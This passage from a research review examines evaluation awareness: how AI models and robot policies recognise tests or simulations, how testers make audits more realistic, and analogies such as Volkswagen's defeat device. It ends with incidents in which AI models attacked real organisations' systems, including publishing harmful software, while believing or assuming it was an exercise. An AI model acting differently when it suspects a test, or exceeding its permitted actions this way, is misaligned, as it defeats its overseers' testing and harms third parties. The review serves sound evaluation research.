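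Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. This gives only a lower limit on how often the model suspects one, and it can rank models in the wrong order. In the scenarios of *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, with reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet the Opus preview did slightly better when the UK AI Security Institute asked the models to identify the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 never said it might be in a test, but the Institute couldn't read its reasoning.

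Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe to separate tests from real use, and the probe can find information that the model's answers don't reveal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded a set of questions in ways that reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the rewording hadn't removed the information. But the probe had learned from labelled examples in the same collection, so it may have relied on differences in subject or style that the model doesn't connect with testing. Outsiders also can't run probes on closed models, because the developers keep the internals private.

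Different measures of how well models recognise tests often give different results. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. For example, how well a model classified transcripts as tests or real use was unrelated to how well a probe could detect that distinction in the model's internal activity. Growth in one measure therefore doesn't imply growth in the others.

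### Whether recognition grows with capability

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use, and reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of software agents at work. The results showed that models could recognise many tests, but not how fast the ability was growing.

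Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether models recognise that they are being tested. The signal was stronger in larger models, across a range of 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that this awareness grows with model size along a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by the same factor.

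The evidence for a law is weak. The team left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that Qwen's training data included some benchmark questions. The upper end of the curve depends on one model, since the next largest had only 27 billion parameters. The team also plotted only the layer where the probe worked best in each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

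Nayan and colleagues found a weaker effect of size when they asked 37 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 chat transcripts. Of these models, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. At the measured rate, a model would have to become about 270 times larger to gain 0.17 from size alone. Switching on a model's reasoning mode made no reliable difference.

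Leading commercial models do better. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed families, the newest model scored highest.

| Developer | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The Anthropic series starts with Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's smallest line, so the rise across the series reflects both model size and release date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro make a fairer comparison. If their scores follow bell curves, the rise from 0.76 to 0.87 means that d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. An observer who had learned nothing new would need about two and a half times as much independent evidence to improve that much.

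These scores partly depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. In another experiment, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took real coding sessions with six models and had all six judge them. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like tests. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have accounted for none. A judge may therefore seem to recognise tests when it is partly recognising another model's style, much as video detectors learn the peculiarities of one generator. The team developed a correction for this, but the AUROCs in the table are uncorrected.

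Training seems to affect how well models recognise tests in ways that model size does not account for. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which such remarks also became much more common after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant only to improve capability. These results are compatible with the finding about reasoning modes, because training a model to reason changes the model itself, while switching reasoning on or off does not.

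Evaluation awareness appears to have risen further in at least one of the newest models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes the evaluation awareness of Google's latest model as "much higher" and finds evidence in both directions on whether this affected its test results. The increase could mean that the model recognises more tests or that it mentions its suspicions more often, depending on how Google measured it.

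### From format to context

A model can recognise a test from its format, such as the layout of a multiple-choice exam, or from its context, such as an implausible reason for a request. Testers can correct a format once and reuse the correction in every test, but context is harder to fix because it differs between scenarios.

Much of small models' ability to recognise tests depends on format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that paired each format with each purpose, so some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

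Larger models may rely less on format to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations cited formatting or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with roughly 12 billion and 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% cited the prompt's apparent purpose or a remembered benchmark.

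A model's explanation may not be its real reason, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests and rewrote them to remove wording typical of tests. This changed the classification in 54% of cases on average for the three smallest models and 42.5% for the three largest. The differences between individual models are large, and all six are much smaller than a leading commercial model.

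If the shift continues in larger models, the easiest fixes to a test will gradually become less effective. This would support the premise that more capable agents notice a larger share of the conflicts in a simulated world, since small models missed conflicts in meaning.

### Making tests harder to recognise

AI companies and outside evaluators often look for misbehaviour with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the output of every program that the tested model runs. The auditor is therefore a simulator much like a generative world model, which makes up each new observation from what has happened so far.

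To measure how convincing these audits are, researchers show a judge model one audit and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit. A judge that was only guessing would produce a rate of 50%. A rate of 10% means the judge picks the real transcript 90% of the time.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and program code so that it didn't have to invent them. In 50 audits that tested whether a coding assistant would cheat, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. A more capable auditor also produced more realistic audits, which shows that greater capability helps models create realistic tests as well as recognise them.

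With real materials, the judge reported inconsistent output from the simulated programs slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of. This is a small piece of evidence that richer worlds are harder to keep consistent, but here the gain in realism easily outweighed the added inconsistencies.

Extra computing power also helps make tests more realistic. In the main method of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the auditor drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy chooses the most realistic result. The table shows the win rates before and after, and the d′ values they imply if the judgements follow bell curves.

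| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The method worked about as well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 4.6 when measured by d′, although rounding makes the d′ values for the lowest win rates imprecise. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified audits at least 93% of the time, because they were so good at it to begin with.

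A related experiment compared three Claude models of increasing capability over 11 rounds of revision to the audits. The audits' win rate rose from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% for the more capable Opus 4.7. Even after all 11 rounds and the extra computing power they used, Opus 4.7 could identify the audits about as easily as Sonnet 4.6 could before any revision.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, mistook audits for real transcripts 66% of the time before the revisions and 83% afterwards. Its judgements still separated the two groups, though in the wrong direction, as did those of the video detector CNNSpot, so the audits were not indistinguishable from real transcripts.

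The same experiment shows why testers shouldn't rely on counting a model's remarks about being tested. Opus 4.7 showed signs of suspecting a test in 19% of the original audits and under 1% of the revised ones, but when asked to compare transcripts, it still identified the revised audits 89% of the time.

Making a test more realistic can also conflict with its purpose. When the auditor revised its messages for realism, it drifted away from the scenario the testers had specified. For GPT-5.5, a measure of how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers also used a similar amount of computing power for longer audits with several branches. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but were much less realistic. Testers with limited computing power may therefore have to choose between finding more failures and making the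 failures they find more believable.

Running the tested model inside the software that customers use, and simulating only the outside world, is like testing a robot on real hardware. This raised the win rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but by at most three percentage points for the other four models. When combined with revision, it raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. The tests used just 24 prompts, and the improvement was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

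### Tasks that look like tests

Models can recognise some tests from the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. To measure only the effect of the environment, it took ordinary coding jobs from its own staff's records, re-created them in its simulator, and asked models to tell the re-created sessions from real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

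When the Institute used the same simulator to test whether models would sabotage safety research, the models could distinguish the tests from real sessions, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. The Institute says this may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for many of the dangerous tasks that testers most want to study. A model familiar with its normal use could therefore suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the simulation is.

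Kissane and colleagues found the same obstacle in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. Real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 such requests from real users, both models remarked in about 1% of cases that they might be in a test.

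These mistakes can help testers. If a model is equally suspicious of a dangerous request in tests and in real use, the test may still predict its behaviour. As the discussion of prior odds showed, the important quantity is how often a scene occurs in tests relative to real use. Tasks that look like tests today may become less suspicious if companies routinely use models for them, but testers want the results before then.

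Newer models can still often tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* also re-created ordinary coding jobs, starting from the first message of 50 real sessions. Even with the most effective single method for improving realism, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the re-created session more than 80% of the time. The best of the older models tested by the Institute did so 62% of the time. The two studies used different simulators and different real sessions, so the gap can't be attributed to better models alone.

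### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues recorded 4,608 runs of six leading models acting as web-browsing agents on four published benchmarks, which measure how often hidden instructions can hijack an agent. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests.

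The researchers then added an explicit statement that the agent was in a test. On the benchmark DoomArena, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated addition of the same length did not reduce it. The drop is large, since attacks ordinarily succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. It shows that an agent can look safer when it believes it is being tested. But an explicit statement may affect a model more than its own vague suspicion does, so ordinary test results may be less distorted.

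The researchers also built their own benchmark, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time. Its tasks were both more realistic and more challenging, so the higher rate can't be attributed to realism alone.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the introduction mentioned that someone would grade the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. These results suggest that almost any reminder of consequences makes models more careful, so the lower compliance under grading is not enough to show that they behave better in tests.

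The direction of the effect also varies. When Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to resemble its response to a test, the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 7.5 percentage points. Shifting the activity towards the model's response to deployment made it safer by a similar amount. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) offers one explanation by distinguishing between kinds of remarks about testing. A model that believes its capabilities are being tested is more likely to comply, presumably because it expects the testers to want the task done. Counting all remarks about testing together can therefore hide two opposite effects.

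*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. It cites one study in which remarks about testing had little causal effect on the benchmark results of open-weight reasoning models. In another, such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and in a third, reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

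Making a test more realistic does not always change the results either. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate of their audits from 4.6% to 32.8%, they found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. They suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain, perhaps 99% or more, whether it is being tested. If so, a moderate improvement in realism could leave the results unchanged even though the model would behave differently once it was sure it was deployed.

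*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### What carries over to robots

The findings about tasks and context probably apply to robots that a VLM directs. Such a robot receives its instructions and any messages from the household as text, and it can interpret the situation its cameras show. It could therefore recognise a staged dilemma even in a perfectly rendered kitchen. If VLMs follow the same trend as language models, newer ones will recognise more of these dilemmas and may not mention it.

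Some of the measurement problems also apply to embodied agents. The author effect in transcripts suggests that a fair comparison of simulated and real rollouts needs the same robot and policy. Otherwise, an observer might recognise the policy's way of moving instead of the simulator. Of the three ways to measure recognition, only probes work on a policy that outputs nothing but movements.

These figures do not apply to robots. The AUROC of 0.89 is for a model that was given a complete transcript and asked where it came from. A robot receives a noisy camera feed while it works, and nobody asks it whether the feed is real. Language models have also read a great deal about how people test AI systems, unlike a small policy trained only on robot recordings. On the other hand, camera images that respond to a robot's movements are harder to fake than text.

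Extra computing power is harder to use this way with embodied agents. The auditor took at most 30 turns in a typical audit, and a copy of the tested model could explain what was wrong with each draft. A generative world model running at 15 frames per second produces 27,000 frames in half an hour, and most policies can't report which ones look false. Testers could use a vision-language model as the critic, or revise only the moments around an important decision, but the critic would have to detect the same flaws as the policy.

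## What robot-controlling models notice about their simulators

A vision-language model (VLM) that directs a robot can write down any suspicion that its situation isn't real. In the SayDo benchmark, Alt measured how often six VLMs did so. The benchmark has eleven hazard tasks, each presented in six settings ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. All six settings include the information that reveals the hazard. Each task also has a harmless version, and ten have a version with a safe way to do the job. The study comprised 11,480 episodes, 3,920 of them hazardous.

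A language model then read the VLMs' reasoning, where their developers made it available, and marked the hazardous episodes in which a VLM seemed to suspect it was being tested.

| Setting | What the VLM works with | Suspected a test | Acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, imagined robot | A description of the scene | 22% | 14% |
| Chat, as the robot | The same, addressed to the robot | 15% | 13% |
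| Image | A camera image in place of the description | 22% | 24% |
| Plan | A sensor log, answered with a full list of commands | 16% | 32% |
| Control loop, text | A new sensor log after each command | 4% | 38% |
| Control loop, simulator | New camera images after each command | 9% | 47% |

The VLMs appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes in the first four settings and 6% in the two control loops. Shorter reasoning does not explain the lower rate in the control loops. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which voiced most of the suspicion, typically wrote about 2,000 words of reasoning per episode in the simulator, compared with 800 to 1,400 in the first four settings.

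### What made the models suspicious

In early versions of the benchmark, VLMs often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately. Alt therefore put one or two innocuous tasks before each hazard, such as picking up the lighter before lighting the candle. In the simulator the VLM did these tasks itself, and in the other settings it read that the robot had already done them. Alt also worded the instructions as a busy colleague or relative might and surrounded them with mundane household or laboratory notes. There are no published suspicion rates for the early versions, so it is unclear how much these changes helped.

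The harmless versions help separate the effect of the hazard from that of the simulator. In the simulator, DeepSeek suspected a test in 32 of 110 hazardous episodes and 15 of 110 harmless ones. The images came from the same renderer, so the extra suspicion probably came from the situation. The hazard may not be the only cause, because the simulated operator argued with the VLM only in hazardous episodes. In the chat about an imagined robot, DeepSeek suspected a test more often in the harmless versions (80%) than in the hazardous ones (61%). A question about an imagined robot may look like a test whether or not it contains a hazard.

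Rendered images had no consistent effect. DeepSeek showed suspicion in 32 of 110 hazardous episodes when camera images replaced the sensor log in the control loop, up from 10. When a single image replaced the written description, DeepSeek's suspicion rate fell from 43% to 33%, while Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 6% to 36%.

The VLMs rarely remarked that their world was simulated, although the images were not photorealistic. Alt gives no rate for these remarks. A VLM might not have noticed, or it might have noticed and had no reason to mention it. It might also have concluded that the images were artificial without inferring that anyone was testing it.

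### Why silence is weak evidence

The three open-weight models accounted for 396 of the 397 hazardous episodes with signs of suspicion, 255 of them from DeepSeek and the rest from Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Fable 5.2 showed none in 603 episodes, but its developer provides only summaries of its reasoning. The two GPT models returned reasoning in only 179 of their 1,280 hazardous episodes, one of which showed signs of suspicion. The differences between open and closed models may therefore reflect how much of their reasoning outsiders can read.

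Alt also set every model to low reasoning effort, which may have left less room for remarks about the environment. Labelling errors probably don't explain the low counts, since relabelling with a revised prompt and with a second model matched the original labels in 97% to 98% of episodes. But all three labellings count only what a model writes, and the audits of coding assistants showed that a model can identify most tests when asked even if it almost never mentions them.

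The simulator experiment was also short compared with how long robots usually operate. Each episode allowed 15 to 40 commands, and the VLM received only the images from its last three turns.

### Suspicion and unsafe actions

The three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. The gap was widest for DeepSeek, at 24% when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. But these figures combine all six settings, and DeepSeek suspected tests most often in chat, where it was nearly always safe anyway. The expected rates below, calculated from Alt's counts, show how often each model would have acted unsafely if suspicion had made no difference within any setting.

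| Model | Unsafe with suspicion | Expected | Unsafe without suspicion | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 28% | 39% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 29% | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 56% | 63% | 63% |

The mix of settings explains about two thirds of DeepSeek's gap and all of Qwen's. For DeepSeek, 62 suspicious episodes were unsafe, compared with about 71 expected from that mix. The difference would be about two standard errors if the episodes were independent, but the ten runs of each task share one scene. Declining could also have led to suspicion, because when a model declined, the operator argued and the episode continued, which may have given the model more occasions to mention a test.

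The benchmark therefore gives only weak evidence that suspicion made these models safer, but it can't rule out a large effect in the closed models, whose suspicions are mostly hidden.

### Available, recognised and used tells

A tell is available to an agent if its observations contain enough information for some detector to distinguish simulation from reality. The agent recognises the tell if it takes the difference as a sign of whether it is in a simulation. It uses the tell if the difference changes its behaviour. Alt measured a form of recognition, but only when a model put it into words.

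An agent can respond to differences between simulation and reality without recognising what they indicate. The block-pushing policies that Wei and colleagues trained on simulated and real data had no evident concept of a simulation, yet they acted differently in the two environments. Probes on four of these policies separated simulated from real observations with 100% accuracy just after the network had processed its inputs. Accuracy was still 74% to 93% at the last layer before the action, so the networks had kept most of this information. In one real run, the policy's actions mostly resembled real demonstrations, even though it had trained on ten times as many simulated ones.

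When a second simulator stood in for reality, giving both simulators identical images lowered a policy's success if their physics differed and raised it if their physics matched. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* similarly reports that, on two of three tasks, policies did worse when two simulators differed only in physics than when they also differed in appearance. A policy may therefore gain less from learning to tell a simulator from reality when the simulator's physics is more accurate.

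Developers also have a practical reason to tell a policy whether its training data came from simulation or the real world. The most successful method in the same paper gave the policy a label for the environment and trained the rest of its internal representation to be similar in both environments. On a real robot, the method's best results on three tasks averaged 21 successes in 30 trials, compared with about 15 for ordinary training on mixed data.

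Other training methods may reduce what a policy retains about its surroundings. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), probes on a policy trained with one such method predicted viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise with accuracy closer to chance. The experiment did not compare simulation with reality, and the policy may still have retained some of this information.

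### Classifiers that learn how two worlds respond

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, trained classifiers to find differences in how two worlds respond to an agent's actions. Their aim was to help an agent practise in one world, such as a simulator, and then perform well in a target world, such as reality. The method works in four steps:

1. Collect a lot of experience in the practice world and a little in the target world.
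2. Train one classifier to estimate, from a situation, an action and its outcome, which world the experience came from.
3. Train a second classifier to estimate the same thing from the situation and action alone.
4. Adjust the agent's reward in the practice world by the difference between the two estimates.

If L is the logarithm of the odds that an experience came from the target world, the adjustment is

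adjustment = L(situation, action, outcome) − L(situation, action)

Suppose the odds are even before the outcome and 1 to 9 afterwards. The adjustment is then log(1/9), about −2.2, which penalises the agent for relying on something that rarely happens in the target world. If an outcome is equally likely in both worlds, the odds don't change and there is no penalty. The second classifier matters because an agent may visit some situations more often in one world, which is not evidence about how the worlds respond.

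The team tested the method on four tasks with simulated robots. In three of them, one of the robot's joints worked in the practice world but not in the target world. In the fourth, only the target world contained an obstacle. On three of the four tasks, the agents did at least as well as agents trained directly in the target world, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience there.

Ordinary training can also make a simulator easier to detect. In one run, the team left the adjustment off for the first 100,000 steps. The agent relied more and more on the joint that would not work in the target world, so the classifiers could more easily identify its experience as practice. After the team switched the adjustment on, the trend reversed, and by about a million steps the agent used only movements that had similar results in both worlds. An agent trained for reward in a flawed simulator may therefore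 come to rely on the flaws and collect more evidence that it is in a simulation, without looking for any.

In a further experiment, the two worlds differed only in one square of a grid, where the commands "up" and "down" had swapped effects. The agent moved at random, so its movements followed the same probabilities in both worlds. An earlier method, whose classifier ignored the agent's commands, never succeeded, while the new method succeeded in 80% of trials. An agent that knows which commands it sent can therefore have evidence that someone watching a recording lacks, so tests of video detectors may underestimate the clues available to a robot.

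These experiments provide little evidence about how easily an agent could recognise a modern simulator. Both worlds were simulated, the team had deliberately made most of the differences between them large, and the classifiers received numbers describing the robot's state instead of camera images. The classifiers also learned from labelled experience in both worlds. There were so few examples from the target world that the team had to add noise to the classifiers' inputs to stop them from memorising those examples. The agent learned only from the adjusted reward, so the results don't show that it recognised either world.

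### Equal competence in both worlds

A VLM may work equally well with simulated and real images whether or not it can tell them apart. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs understand sequences of household actions. The model receives either ordered actions and shuffled images or ordered images and shuffled actions, and must put the shuffled items in order. Most of the questions came from a physics simulator, but the team also wrote 960 based on real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace.

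InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight VLM, performed about as well on the real videos as on the simulated ones. Across sequences of three to ten steps, it correctly placed an average of 48% of neighbouring images with real videos and 45% with simulated ones. For actions, the averages were 57% and 52%. The real and simulated questions showed different scenes and activities, so the model's slightly higher scores on real video could be because those questions were easier.

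The team also varied how the simulator drew its images, from basic rendering to frames that an image generator had restyled to look real. These changes made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 300 questions. A much wider field of view did reduce its accuracy, so the test could detect some effects of changing the images.

These results support using simulation to measure a VLM's skill, but the models were scored only on giving the correct order. A model could have recognised every simulated image as simulated and still given the same answers. The equal scores therefore show that the visible differences had little effect on this task. They don't show whether a VLM would recognise those differences or use them when deciding whether to light a candle beneath a curtain.

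### The missing matched experiment

No published study seems to have given VLMs or robot policies matched real and simulated episodes and measured whether they recognise which is which. Wei and colleagues come closest, but their probes showed only that a cue distinguishing the two was available, not that the policies recognised it. Those policies had also trained in the simulator used in the study. Alt looked for suspicion only in artificial settings and intends to repeat the experiments on a physical robot.

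The 9% rate of suspicion in the simulator is hard to interpret without a comparison to the same tasks in a real kitchen. If the same models also suspected a test in 9% of the real tasks, the simulator would not have made them more suspicious. If they never suspected one there, something about the simulator would be causing the suspicion in some episodes, and their remarks would be strong evidence that they were in a simulator.

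A matched experiment would use the same robot, policy, tasks and starting positions in the real world and the simulator. About 270 episodes in each world would be enough to put an AUROC of 0.55 two standard errors above guessing. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite for physical tests, the real episodes would take about 11 hours of human work, and reproducing the room in the simulator would take more time. Researchers could ask a VLM which world each episode came from and use probes on other policies. They could then check separately whether the difference between the worlds changed how the VLM or the other policies behaved.

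## Cases where a system judged whether it was being tested

A few systems outside the laboratory have already judged whether they were being tested and acted accordingly. The best-documented example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice alleging that this software could detect an official emissions test. During a test, the software kept the emissions controls working well enough to pass. In normal driving, it switched to a mode in which the car emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A staff briefing from the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015), gives this range and puts the number of affected US cars at about 480,000. Volkswagen later told EPA that its larger diesels had similar software, which brought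 the total to about 590,000, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The car had no learned policy and no concept of a test. People wrote the rule, which relied on ordinary signals from the vehicle. A system therefore needs little to recognise some tests, though the case can't show what AI agents will learn to do.

### Why a crude detector was enough

In the official test, a car drives on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Regulators standardise the test to make results comparable, but few ordinary trips resemble it. The total variation distance between a test and a normal drive was therefore close to 1, even though the engine, fuel and exhaust were real. More realistic rollers would not have helped, because the car could identify the test from the schedule alone.

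The software could also tolerate false alarms. In an invented example, if one trip in a million is an official test, and a detector responds to every test and to one ordinary trip in 10,000, only about 1% of its detections are correct. But each false alarm only makes the car run cleanly for one trip, so the detector still works almost perfectly for cheating. Making tests rare can keep an agent unsure whether it is in one, but that doesn't protect testers from a system that loses little by behaving well whenever it might be in a test.

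### How road measurements exposed it

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on real roads rather than imitations of them. The team, from West Virginia University, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study.

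One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on these routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The congressional briefing identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat. Both were below the limit on the laboratory's rollers. The first car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, so its road emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory emissions. Cold engines could not explain the higher road emissions, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less.

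A difference between a car's laboratory and road emissions is not enough to establish the cause. The third car also emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly route, though it met the standard elsewhere. The Passat stayed below the limit at a steady speed on some flat stretches of highway. Volkswagen told regulators that technical issues and unexpected driving conditions caused the excess emissions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update.

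The California Air Resources Board then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, found little improvement, and widened its investigation. In the meetings that followed, Volkswagen disclosed that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for official testing. Regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The notice came sixteen months after the university's study.

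Road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but investigators found out why only after repeated tests, commercial pressure and an admission. Investigators of a learned policy might never get such an admission, because no engineer would have written the rule.

US regulations partly avoid this difficulty by defining a defeat device by its effect. A device counts as one if it makes emissions controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Regulators therefore don't have to prove that the software recognises a test. Robot testers could likewise compare a robot's behaviour in tests and in use without first determining whether its policy recognises a test.

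Europe went further and moved part of the approval test for new cars onto the road, instead of making the laboratory more like a road. This change began before the scandal. A European Commission working group was already drafting the new tests when ICCT (2014) published an analysis of 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Cheating software would then have to distinguish test trips from other trips on public roads, which is harder than recognising a fixed schedule, though not necessarily impossible.

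Road tests work well for measuring exhaust emissions because a dirty car pollutes on nearly every trip, and one more dirty trip does little harm. Robot accidents are often too rare to find through real-world testing, and each one could hurt someone.

### When virtual machines became ordinary

Computer security has a longer history with detectable tests. Analysts often run a suspicious program in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and some malicious programs stay inactive if they detect one. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency* (2007) that making virtual machines undetectable was impractical. A virtual machine can run ordinary programs correctly, and so be useful, without matching real hardware in every other respect. Robot simulators can likewise predict policy scores even if they are distinguishable from reality.

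But as virtual machines spread to ordinary servers, detecting one stopped implying an analyst's test. Suppose all analysts' computers are virtual. If 1% of ordinary computers are too, detecting a virtual machine multiplies the odds of a test by 100. If 80% are, it multiplies the odds by only 1.25, even though the imitation has not improved.

Proposals to make reality resemble tests aim for the same effect. But companies adopted virtual servers because they were useful, not to help analysts. Robot owners have no comparable reason to give a working robot simulated camera images.

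### Models that took reality for a simulation

In 2026, AI models made the opposite mistake. They were software agents, but like robots they had to judge from their observations whether their actions had real consequences. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed on 30 July that the company's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In each incident, the model's task was to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

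A later alignment assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The models differed in how they described the systems they attacked.

| Model | How it described its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Time ran out while it prepared a further attack |
| Internal research model | Simulated, and eventually real | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
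| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Only the first two models mistook reality for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it had found was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. It had also tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work.

Before publishing harmful software on a public site, Mythos 5 reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates on its connections, which were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the situation was staged. The site removed the software within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. Mythos 5 took those systems for scripted parts of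 the exercise.

The date was poor evidence because a model's training data ends before its developers test or deploy it, so in both settings it should expect dates later than any it has learned about. In a later simulated test, one of Anthropic's models also misjudged how ordinary such dates are in real use when it argued that the real year was 2025.

The research model investigated more carefully. After its target machine shut down, the model wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and ran tests to find out. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. Much later, after breaking into another organisation's system, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

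### Misjudgement or indifference

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had arguably been reasonable to believe their instructions. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had disregarded or misread evidence that the situation was real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it had been too confident in inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and these incidents show that a stated suspicion can also be unreliable evidence of what the model believes.

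In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of each model the evidence from its run, one piece at a time.

| Model | Evidence it called real during the run | Evidence fresh copies called real |
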